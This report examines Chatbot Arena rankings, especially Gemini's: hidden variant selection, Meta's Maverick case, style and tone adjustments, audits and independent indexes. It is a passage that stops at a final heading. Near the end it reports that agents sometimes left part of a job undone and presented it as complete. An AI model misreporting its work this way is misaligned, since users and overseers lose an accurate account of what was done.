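Singh and colleagues reply in their appendix that a company would rarely test identical copies. Variants differ in their training data, settings and random starting points, so the company gains from these differences as well as from luck, and the gain from the differences never fades. They call the whole gain a bias, while the Arena uses the word only for the part due to luck.

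The Arena is right about the score itself. If voters prefer one version by 46 points and the company releases that version, a score 46 points higher is correct. But the score is misleading as a measure of how good the company's models are in general. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compared a slightly weaker family of models with a stronger one. The company with the weaker family tested many variants and released the best, while the other company submitted a single model. The weaker family ranked higher. A customer choosing between the two released models would still learn which one voters preferred, but an investor judging which company had the better technology could reach the wrong conclusion.

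The trait a company selects for matters more than the number of points. If the top-scoring finalist writes friendly, confident answers and scores 1340, while another makes fewer mistakes but scores 1310, a company that picks by Arena score will release the friendly one. Developers normally weigh many tests when choosing, as Singh and colleagues note, but a clear lead on the Arena can tip the decision. If a company did this at every release, its models would drift towards the voters' taste even if it never trained on their votes. Google has not explained how it chose which experimental versions to release, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave the Arena.

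The Arena defended itself by saying that companies could not simply report their highest test result, because it published only the score of the model they released. Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. The rule therefore encourages the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It also hides useful information, because a company whose 21 variants all score well has probably built a better family of models than a company with only one that does.

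Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues called for a public limit on how many variants a company can test at a time, for example three, and for permanent publication of every score.

Knowing how many versions a company tested would also help people judge whether a lead is real. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence when the company may have secretly tried many versions. The required lead depends on how similar the versions are. If they get the same questions right and wrong, each extra version adds little chance of a lucky result. In the scenarios they examined, 27 related versions increased the required lead by as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would.

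They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their results on fixed tests. On the older of its two versions, the top model's lead passes an ordinary significance test. It would still pass if the company had secretly tried up to about 13 to 17 versions, depending on how similar they were. If the company had tried 27, as Meta did on the Arena, the lead would pass only if the versions were very similar. Only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models in that ranking passed the ordinary test, even before any allowance for hidden versions.

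The reduction from 27 to between 5 and 19 may be too large for the Arena. On a fixed test, every version answers the same questions, so chance affects their scores in largely the same way. On the Arena, each private version gets different voters, prompts and opponents, so the errors in their scores are probably more independent. If so, the allowance for hidden versions should be closer to the full 27. Yang and Chen also assume that the company fixed its list of versions before it saw any results. Their guarantee doesn't cover a company that uses the votes to train a new version and then tests that one too.

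### Llama 4 Maverick

The critics' best-known example is Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model, in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) recounts. Meta's own materials stated that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta never released that version, and the downloadable one did much worse on the Arena, according to TechCrunch.

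The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see what voters had preferred, and added the downloadable version to the ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta had not interpreted the rules as the Arena expected, and that the Arena would update them.

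Besides choosing the best of its candidates, Meta released a different model from the one that earned the score. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the winner at least gives the public the model that was ranked. Nobody outside Meta could use the ranked model to check whether it was also good at coding or at getting facts right.

Google largely avoided this fault with its experimental releases. Gemini-Exp-1114 was available in AI Studio on the day the Arena announced its score, under a name that distinguished it from the regular Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anyone who doubted the ranking could test the model on their own questions, which was not possible with Meta's experimental Maverick.

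This defence is limited because users had to trust that the model in AI Studio was the one Arena voters had judged. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that the two matched in early 2025. The same doubt applies to the chat version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp-03-25 in Google's app.

Public access also doesn't prevent selection. Google could have tested ten versions and released the one that voters liked best. The ranked model would then be the released model, and its score would become accurate as more votes averaged out any early luck, but the public still wouldn't know which versions Google had rejected.

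### The rules in 2026

The Arena's current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, addresses what Meta did. A company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The company must also give the Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

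A model can appear in the ranking shortly before the public can use it elsewhere. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company must then publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score, and visitors must be able to choose it by name on the Arena in the meantime. If the company misses the deadline, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

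This may be how Gemini 4 Argon led the ranking on 30 September 2026 while Google was still offering it only to selected users. If so, Google had until 14 October to make it generally available, and people could try it on the Arena before then. That would be less open than Google's November 2024 releases, but much more open than Meta's handling of Maverick.

The "preliminary" label on pre-release scores doesn't show how many versions the company tried. Yang and Chen wrote in September 2026 that the public still didn't know how many private variants were behind leaderboard results or how similar those variants were to one another.

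They suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tested and require a record showing that the candidates were fixed before any results came in. The number alone would not be enough, since a company could test five versions, learn from the votes and build a sixth to suit the voters. A leaderboard could also score the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice. This would remove any advantage from lucky early votes, but the company would still benefit from choosing the version that best suited the voters.

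## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

A company that releases its best-scoring version gets a model suited to voters' taste, including their taste in presentation. Arena voters tend to prefer answers that are longer, have more formatting, or sound cheerful. In August 2024 the site began estimating how much length and formatting contributed to each score and publishing a second ranking with that effect removed. Gemini-Exp-1114 fell from first place to fourth in the second ranking, but Gemini-Exp-1206 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both.

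LMSYS wanted to explain why OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. It developed a method called style control, which moved GPT-4o mini down and the leading Claude models up.

### Style control, step by step

A program first counts four features of each answer. One is its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes. The others are its headings, its lists and its passages in bold. For each feature, the program then compares the two answers in a battle:

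difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token gap comes to 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60).

The program then puts the differences on a common scale, so that the effect of an extra heading can be compared with the effect of extra length. LMSYS wrote only that it "normalizes" them. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method for their own voting site and defined one unit as one standard deviation across all battles.

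The last step is to recalculate the Arena scores with the four differences added to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

L = ln 10 × (a − b)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, each *z* is one of the rescaled differences, and each *γ* is a coefficient for how strongly that feature affects votes. If every *γ* is zero, this is the ordinary Arena formula. Logistic regression fits the scores and the coefficients to the votes at the same time. The resulting scores estimate how the models would do in battles where both answers had the same length and formatting.

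The method works because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. A wins 60% of the 750 in which its answer is longer and 48% of the 250 in which its answer is shorter. Overall, A wins 57%, which corresponds to a lead of 49 points. But A usually writes the longer answer, and it wins more often when it does. If the length differences are equally large in both directions, A's estimated lead at equal length is only 28 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

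LMArena released the code behind its adjusted rankings as a free package, Arena-Rank, so anyone can repeat the calculation. It also publishes the history of its text scores with and without the adjustment.

### Length mattered most

LMSYS ran the regression on its August 2024 votes with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, formatting only | Coefficient, length only | Arena points per standard unit, all four |
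|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 3 |

Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Arena points. An answer one standard unit longer than its rival therefore has an advantage equal to a 43-point lead, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 56%. LMSYS didn't publish the size of a standard unit with its coefficients, so the 43 points don't translate directly into a number of words. If the unit were 0.33, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain 43 points.

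Long answers often contain lists and headings, so it is hard to tell whether voters are responding to length or formatting. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled because it then included some of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting hardly changed the coefficient for length.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable, though they differ between tasks. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it returned the search leaderboard to unadjusted scores while it studied why.

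Style only partly determines which answer wins a battle. Liu (2026), in a personal blog post, tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 11 surface features, without using the answers' meaning. Liu's statistical model rated a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For battles between models of nearly equal strength, the figure was 58.5%.

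Liu's conclusion that "formatting decides the winner" when models are evenly matched overstates a result not far above guessing. But a small advantage can still matter at the top of the table, where a few points separate the leaders. The coefficient for length dropped by 76% in the close battles. Liu's calculation had no term for each model's strength, and stronger models often write more, so length was probably a proxy for quality in uneven battles. Style control largely avoids this problem by estimating every model's strength alongside the effects of style.

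### Gemini's ranks after the adjustment

The charge that Gemini won on looks fits some versions much better than others.

| Version | Date of ranking | Unadjusted rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp-0801 | August 2024 | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp-0827 | August 2024 | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash Exp-0827 | August 2024 | Joint 6th | 9th |
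| Gemini-Exp-1114 | November 2024 | Joint 1st | 4th |
| Gemini-Exp-1121 | December 2024 | 2nd | 4th |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | December 2024 | 1st | Joint 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (May version) | June 2025 | 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (June version) | June 2025 | 1st | 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | – | Joint 1st |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | 1st |
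| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | – | 1st |

In LMSYS's first adjusted ranking, the two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro kept their place, though OpenAI's GPT-4o climbed from fifth to tie with them. On the harder prompts, Exp-0827 rose from joint second to tie for first with ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The smaller Flash version fell from sixth to ninth. Adjusting for length alone would have put it eighth, and adjusting for formatting alone ninth. An older preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from April 2024, fell from 11th to 18th. Small models from Google's rivals fell by similar or larger amounts, with GPT-4o mini going from sixth to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

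Exp-1114's drop to fourth, which The Decoder reported at the time, is the critics' best evidence. The leaders were close together, so a fall of three places doesn't show how many points the model lost. But style could plausibly explain much of its success. Its 62% win rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals an 85-point lead. If its answers were on average one standard unit longer than Claude's, length would account for about half of that lead.

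In early December, Exp-1121 also ranked lower with style control (fourth) than without it (second), according to the email newsletter Superintelligence.

Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) lists Exp-1206 first both overall and with style control, and the newsletter adds that it shared first place under style control with OpenAI's November version of GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that on 24 January 2025 Exp-1206 still shared first place under style control, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. So within a month of Exp-1114, Google had a model whose first place did not depend on long or heavily formatted answers. Google has not explained what it changed.

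That January, another experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, took the lead in the unadjusted rankings. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* says the model "still needs work" only on style control, which it describes as how the model formats its outputs. This interpretation is backwards, because a model that drops under style control has formatting or length that voters like, and the adjustment removes that advantage.

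Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena's table kept by the makers of a desktop chat app, shows two rankings side by side as of 12 June 2025. Google's top two entries, whose scores closely match those of the June and May previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro, are first and second in both. A third Google model falls from third in the first ranking to sixth in the second, and an xAI model falls from third to eighth.

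Style control became the Arena's default view in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, so later first-place rankings are already adjusted for style. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* for October 2025 shows Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 points from 54,137 votes, sharing first place with a version of Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 3 Pro's lead in text, reported in *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, also came after the change.

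Long or heavily formatted answers are also a poor explanation for Gemini 4's place at the top. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page (2026), which copies entries from the Arena's dataset, labels them as style-controlled. Argon was first on 22 October 2026 with 1517 ± 7 points, and Carbon was first on 28 October with 1528 ± 9. Argon's margin of error overlapped with those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder, both at 1509, so its lead was less certain than its rank suggests.

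### Did Gemini's appeal wear off?

A model that wins votes through style might do well on the first question of a conversation and worse on later ones. Gemini's 2025 results seem to fit that pattern. On the version of LMArena that opened in May 2025, a user could ask a follow-up question after voting. The site then picked two new models and gave both the winning answer from the previous round. About 70% of votes were on the first question in a session.

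LMArena found that every Gemini model had a lower style-controlled score with later votes included than with the first votes alone. OpenAI's o4-mini also lost points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained.

But the new models were anonymous and usually came from a different company than the last winner, so voters weren't getting tired of Gemini in particular. When LMArena looked only at follow-ups where the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model, the decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller. Gemini seems to have had trouble continuing conversations that another company's model had started. That is a weakness on the Arena, but it is little evidence of whether Gemini's own answers were superficial.

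### Cheerful answers win more often

Length and formatting are easy to count, but tone is harder. The standard version of style control does not measure tone, although the DeepSeek paper mentions it among the things style control removes.

In 2025 the site tried an extended version called sentiment control. According to Arena, it also accounted for the number of emojis and the tone of each chatbot's answers, from very negative to very positive. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation, and to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself.

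Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of the very negative answers were replies to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. A positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting.

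Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings under sentiment control, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Arena did not name any Gemini model as rising or falling in its discussion of the results, so its examples don't show whether Gemini depended on cheerfulness as much as Grok 3 did.

A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead, but this isn't comparable to the 43 points for a standard unit of length. The 43 points come from a regression that accounts for each model's strength, while the 64% is a raw count. If newer and better models also tend to be more cheerful, their ability explains some of the 100-point lead.

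A cheerful answer can be honest, and the labels were not meant to detect flattery. But Arena's instructions define a negative tone as "slightly dismissive, mildly critical, frustrated, mildly negative", so honest criticism, such as politely pointing out a flaw in someone's essay, could fall into the category that lost most often.

Liu tested flattery more directly by including a sycophancy score among the 11 features, and found no detectable link between the score and winning. This is weak evidence against the idea that voters simply reward praise, because Liu worked only with surface features of the text. Such a score may detect phrases like "What a great question!" but can't show whether a chatbot agreed with a user who was wrong.

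### Lists and bold text in the RSI Arena

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues ran a comparison outside the main site. They had ten AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each train a chatbot from the same unfinished NVIDIA model. People at a San Francisco conference and online then compared the ten chatbots and NVIDIA's own finished version in blind battles. In a second stage, each AI model received the votes on its chatbot and had three days to improve it before another round of voting.

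The RSI Arena used the same four style features as the main site but estimated its own coefficients from 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second. The table converts the coefficients to points per standard unit, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Main Arena, August 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) |
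| Lists | 5 | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) |
| Headings | 4 | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) |
| Bold text | 3 | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) |

In the first stage, lists and bold text had larger estimated effects than length, the opposite of what LMSYS had found two years earlier. But the intervals are so wide that length could have had the largest effect. In the second stage, ten days later, length did have the largest estimate, and the effect of bold text disappeared. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so a few hundred votes can't reliably separate the effects of length and formatting. The results therefore don't show that voters' taste had moved from one to the other. The evidence that lists affected votes is stronger, because they did so in both stages.

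In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues had already excluded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, so skimming can't fully explain the preference. They think people preferred complete and detailed answers.

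Style control cut the gap between the best and worst of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208. The best one, which GPT-6 Astra had trained, trailed NVIDIA's version by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterward, at 1,095 points to 1,094.

The two chatbots were level again after the second stage, at 1,061 and 1,054. But in an extra round of 65 direct battles, NVIDIA's version won 39 and the Astra-trained chatbot won 18. The round was small, and it included some battles with web search, which are excluded from the ratings. Still, it illustrates how people may clearly prefer one chatbot's actual answers even when the adjusted ratings are tied. The tie is only a prediction of what they would choose if the answers looked alike.

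### What style control can get wrong

That prediction rests on existing votes rather than an experiment. LMSYS pointed out in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. These would randomly assign voters a long or short version of the same content, with or without formatting, so any difference in votes could then be attributed to style.

Without such a trial, the adjustment can overcorrect. In LMSYS's example, a chatbot that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. People vote for the answer because it is right, but the regression attributes part of the win to length. A model that often reasons carefully then loses points it deserved.

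Style control can also remove too little. Its four standard features do not include friendliness, flattery or false confidence. If these win votes, the extra points stay in the model's adjusted score and look like quality. A company seeking a high rank under style control would gain less from longer answers than before, but just as much from a warmer tone.

Both problems may affect one result in the RSI Arena. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained the lowest-rated chatbot, whose median answer was only 61 tokens long. After it received the votes, it trained a version with a median of 508 tokens. The chatbot's gap to NVIDIA's version, after style control, shrank from 207 points to 35.

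If style control had removed the whole effect of length, longer answers alone should not have produced this gain. The new answers may have been better, since 61 tokens is often too few to answer a question properly, or the adjustment may have missed some of the effect of such an extreme change in length. The votes are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Among the ten chatbots of the first stage, those with longer answers tended to have higher ratings, and the adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.72.

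Length alone did not determine the other chatbots' scores. The chatbot trained using a model from the Chinese company StepFun gained 98 points, although its answers stayed almost the same length. The Astra-trained chatbot's median answer length fell from 519 tokens to 305, but its score stayed level with that of NVIDIA's version.

A fair ranking might reward some formatting, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow and a table can make a comparison clearer. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may care about that and prefer the unadjusted ranking. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know which model reasons better, though neither ranking measures whether the answers are true.

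### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI argues that Arena voters often reward false answers, and that no statistical correction can fix the results. Its staff examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it competes with the Arena and gains if companies stop trusting free votes from the public.

It gives two examples. In one, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the losing answer placed it correctly. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

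The examples show that voters sometimes pick false answers, but Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or how it counted ties. If it chose battles that looked suspicious, or if many of the votes were between two similar answers, a high rate of disagreement would be expected. Surge also treats every disagreement as the voter's mistake by heading the result "52% Wrong".

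Taken at face value, the figure would mean that Arena votes are about as informative as coin tosses, which would disagree with Surge half the time. But votes in the RSI Arena, which uses a similar system, did reflect real differences in ability. Chatbots that came closer to NVIDIA's version on 12 ability tests also tended to win more votes, with a correlation of 0.73. The RSI Arena's voters were a different and perhaps more attentive group, though, who passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic.

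Surge also claims that voters skim for two seconds before choosing, but offers no measurements to support this. Some people do vote too fast. In the first stage of the RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues discarded 23% of the votes, mostly because of checks on reading time and noise. They discarded 9% in the second stage.

Careless voting does less harm to a ranking than Surge suggests if the mistakes are random. Random mistakes push every win rate towards 50% and narrow the gaps between scores, but with enough votes the order stays the same because they favour no model. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are more serious. Surge believes the voter in the cake pan battle chose the false answer because it looked more confident. If voters regularly do this, models that sound confident will rise in the ranking, and style control won't correct for it when both answers have the same length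 and formatting.

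## Whether high Arena ranks matched other measures

Arena voters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer, so a first-place rank should be checked against measures that don't use their votes. Gemini's ranks matched other measures for some versions but not others. Some close observers found the early Gemini leaders weaker than their ranks suggested, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon led both the Arena and an independent index. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released between those two, did better on the tests than with Arena voters.

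### Karpathy's complaint

Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI engineer, wrote in April 2025 that he had become "a bit suspicious" of the Arena. According to The Decoder, he had noticed that a Gemini model ranked first, "way above the second best", but worked less well for him than he expected from its rank. Around the same time, he found Claude 3.5 one of the best models for everyday use, though it ranked much lower. He also saw small models rank near the top despite having little knowledge of the world.

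The Decoder doesn't say which Gemini version he meant. It probably wasn't Exp-1114 or Exp-1121, since both only tied for first. His experience resembles Willison's with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both men write software and may want different things from a chatbot than the average Arena voter.

Beebom's *Google’s Experimental Gemini Model Tops the Leaderboard, But Stumbles in My Tests* made a similar criticism of Exp-1114, which solved only one of four short puzzles. The model counted two r's in "strawberry" and proposed balancing a carton of eggs on a bottle. It also failed a riddle about how many brothers and sisters are in a family. The speaker has three brothers, each brother has two brothers, and the speaker's sister has three brothers. The speaker must be a woman, so there are three brothers and two sisters, but Exp-1114 answered four brothers and one sister.

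OpenAI's o1-preview solved both the egg puzzle and the riddle, yet Arena voters had preferred Exp-1114 in 56% of battles between the two models. Four puzzles of a kind known to trip up chatbots are weak evidence of a model's general ability, but the results make it harder to accept Exp-1114's first place for hard prompts, a ranking that also surprised the reviewer.

### Ranking models by use

Karpathy suggested another ranking, based on how much people use each model through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models. Willison quotes his argument that these customers have real work to do, run their own private tests, and have good reason to choose well, so their choices reflect both ability and cost. Karpathy thought such a ranking would be very hard to game, though he didn't think OpenRouter yet had enough users or variety.

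The order of models in OpenRouter's monthly table from the end of April 2025 was very different from the Arena's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20th on the Arena, was first with 1.21 trillion tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, was second with 1.04 trillion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Arena's leader that month, was eighth with 228 billion, but the table marked it as new, so it may not have had a full month to gain users.

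Willison liked the idea but saw that one large customer could change the ranking by switching models. On these figures, a customer who moved 100 billion tokens a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash would have put Gemini first. The table also counts tokens instead of decisions, so a model that writes more gets more credit for the same job. The fifth-ranked model was a free version of a DeepSeek model. A ranking based on use also can't assess a model that few people can buy, such as Gemini 4 Carbon when it came out.

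### Gemini on an independent index

Artificial Analysis runs models through about ten tests and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, which uses no Arena votes. In 2025 the tests included exam questions, competition mathematics and programming problems, on which a friendly tone does not raise a model's score.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked the model first on 18 November 2025, the day it took the lead on the Arena. It scored 3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had the best score on five of the ten tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it reached 37%, more than 10 percentage points above the previous record. An ability to please voters would not by itself have produced these results.

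The same article says that Google had the leading language model "for the first time", so Gemini 2.5 Pro never led the index, although it ranked first on the Arena in March and June 2025.

Google's lead depended partly on the choice of tests. Version 4.0 of the index dropped three older tests, two of which Gemini 3 Pro had led. The Decoder reported that it placed third on the new version with 48 points, behind GPT-5.2 with 50 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 49. GPT-5.2 was also newer than the model Gemini had beaten, so the change of tests wasn't the only reason Gemini fell. Arena voters still ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in early 2026.

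The mismatch then reversed. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) put Google's new model 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But a month later Anthropic led the Arena's text ranking, according to Codesota's *Model arena, by the numbers* (2026), a third-party copy of the results. If Google was training mainly to win votes, it did not succeed with this model.

By July, Google had no model in the index's top ten. In *Gemini掉出全球前十* ("Gemini falls out of the global top ten"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported that the new Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50 points, no more than its predecessor, though it needed less than half the time per task. Google had said in May that it expected to release the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro within a month, but had not.

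Meanwhile, rivals were releasing strong models. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 within 3 points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of its cost per task. The index had also shifted towards agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Two of its ten tests measured agents in November 2025, and by June 2026 three such tests made up half of the index's weight, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google did badly in July, but this isn't evidence against the Arena, because Gemini was probably not leading the text ranking then either.

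Google retook first place on the Arena with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and on the index with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon scored 59 points on version 5 of the index and had the top score in four of the index's nine tests. Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index for coding agents, and models from Moonshot, Meta and xAI beat it in a test of office-style knowledge work.

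| Version | Place on the Arena (text) | Other results from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Exp-1114, November 2024 | Joint 1st, 4th with style control | Solved one of Beebom's four puzzles |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | 1st | Never first on the index, 8th in use on OpenRouter |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1st | 1st on the index, by 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February and March 2026 | Behind Anthropic | 1st on the index, by 4 points |
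| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 1st | 1st on the index, 2nd for coding agents |

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes tests with fixed questions as narrow and prone to contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions in training. Version 5 of the index reduces this risk because it mostly uses private data. It also gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Raschka, 2026). Carbon's lead is therefore harder to attribute to memorised answers or one narrow skill.

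### What matching ranks say about inflation

A model can be the best available and still have an inflated score. In the Arena's table for 22 November 2026, Carbon is 15 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, the highest-ranked model from another company. If private testing and a cheerful tone had added 12 of those points, Carbon would still be ahead of every rival company's model without them, and its place on the index would be the same.

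Carbon's first place on both rankings is good evidence that it is a strong model, and makes it unlikely that voters chose it only for its appealing style. But the index can't show how many Arena points Google gained by choosing the version that voters liked best.

Disagreement between the measures is also hard to interpret. Voters may value a good poem or a clear explanation that no test in the index rewards. The two measures can also differ widely for reasons unrelated to Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index in mid-November 2026, but a few days later no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of Arena's text table. The new model may not have been in the table yet, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had joined in September.

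A comparison across many models would better show whether Google's models regularly score higher on the Arena than other companies' models with the same index score, which would suggest that Google has some special way of winning votes. The few cases here show no such pattern, since 2.5 Pro did better with voters than on the index and 3.1 Pro did worse.

The Artificial Analysis index also depends partly on subjective judgment. In mid-2026 its most heavily weighted test used AI models as judges, and Arena has found that such judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people do. Artificial Analysis rotated its judges, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

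### Short chats and long tasks

In November 2026 the leading company varied across the Arena's own rankings. Gemini 4 held the top three places for text, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth. Yang reports that Fable 5.2 was first in the overall ranking for agents, with Gemini 4 Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon 11th. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) has Fable 5.2 first by 107 points, with Neon fourth and Carbon seventh.

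The agent ranking, which began in June 2026, doesn't ask people to choose between two answers. As Arena explains, the site assigns a model at random to a session in which a user sets a task, and the model works on it with tools such as a command line and web search. The site then records several outcomes, including whether the user approved the result, praised it or complained, how well the model took corrections, and how often its commands failed. For each outcome it calculates:

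effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

Tasks are assigned at random, so a model can't do well just by drawing easy ones. The site then averages the effects into one ranking. It has revised the outcomes more than once. According to Arena, until 30 September a model earned credit for fixing a mistake a user pointed out, but not for getting things right the first time.

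Small differences in error rates matter more in long tasks. In one week that Arena studied, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and any mistake ruins the job, the first completes 84% of its 17-step tasks and the second 60%. In a battle over a single answer, if voters always preferred a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise chose at random, the better model would win only 51% of the time, a lead of 7 rating points.

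Carbon's lead over Argon on the Arena's text ranking is also 7 points. On the index, which includes tests of longer work, Carbon scored 59 and Argon 50. Arena voters preferred Carbon only slightly, even though it was clearly better at harder tasks.

Running a finished program also exposes mistakes that a quick reader would miss. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented it as complete. Someone who tries to run the program is more likely to notice this than someone who judges a chat answer by how it reads.

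Fable 5.2 is also slow. Its median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 for Carbon. The extra work may help with a difficult program, but it adds little to an answer about dinner recipes.

The agent ranking also counts users' reactions, so it isn't a pure test of ability. In coding, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 196 points on the whole index but by 45 on task completion alone. Much of its advantage comes from the other outcomes, including praise from users.

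Google's results on long tasks have been mixed. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% on APEX-Agents, a test of AI agents, against 45.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Each score had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two models may have tied. On a Surge AI test in which agents must follow long company policies, Argon came fifth with 36.6%, far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%.

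### 115 voters and their own rankings

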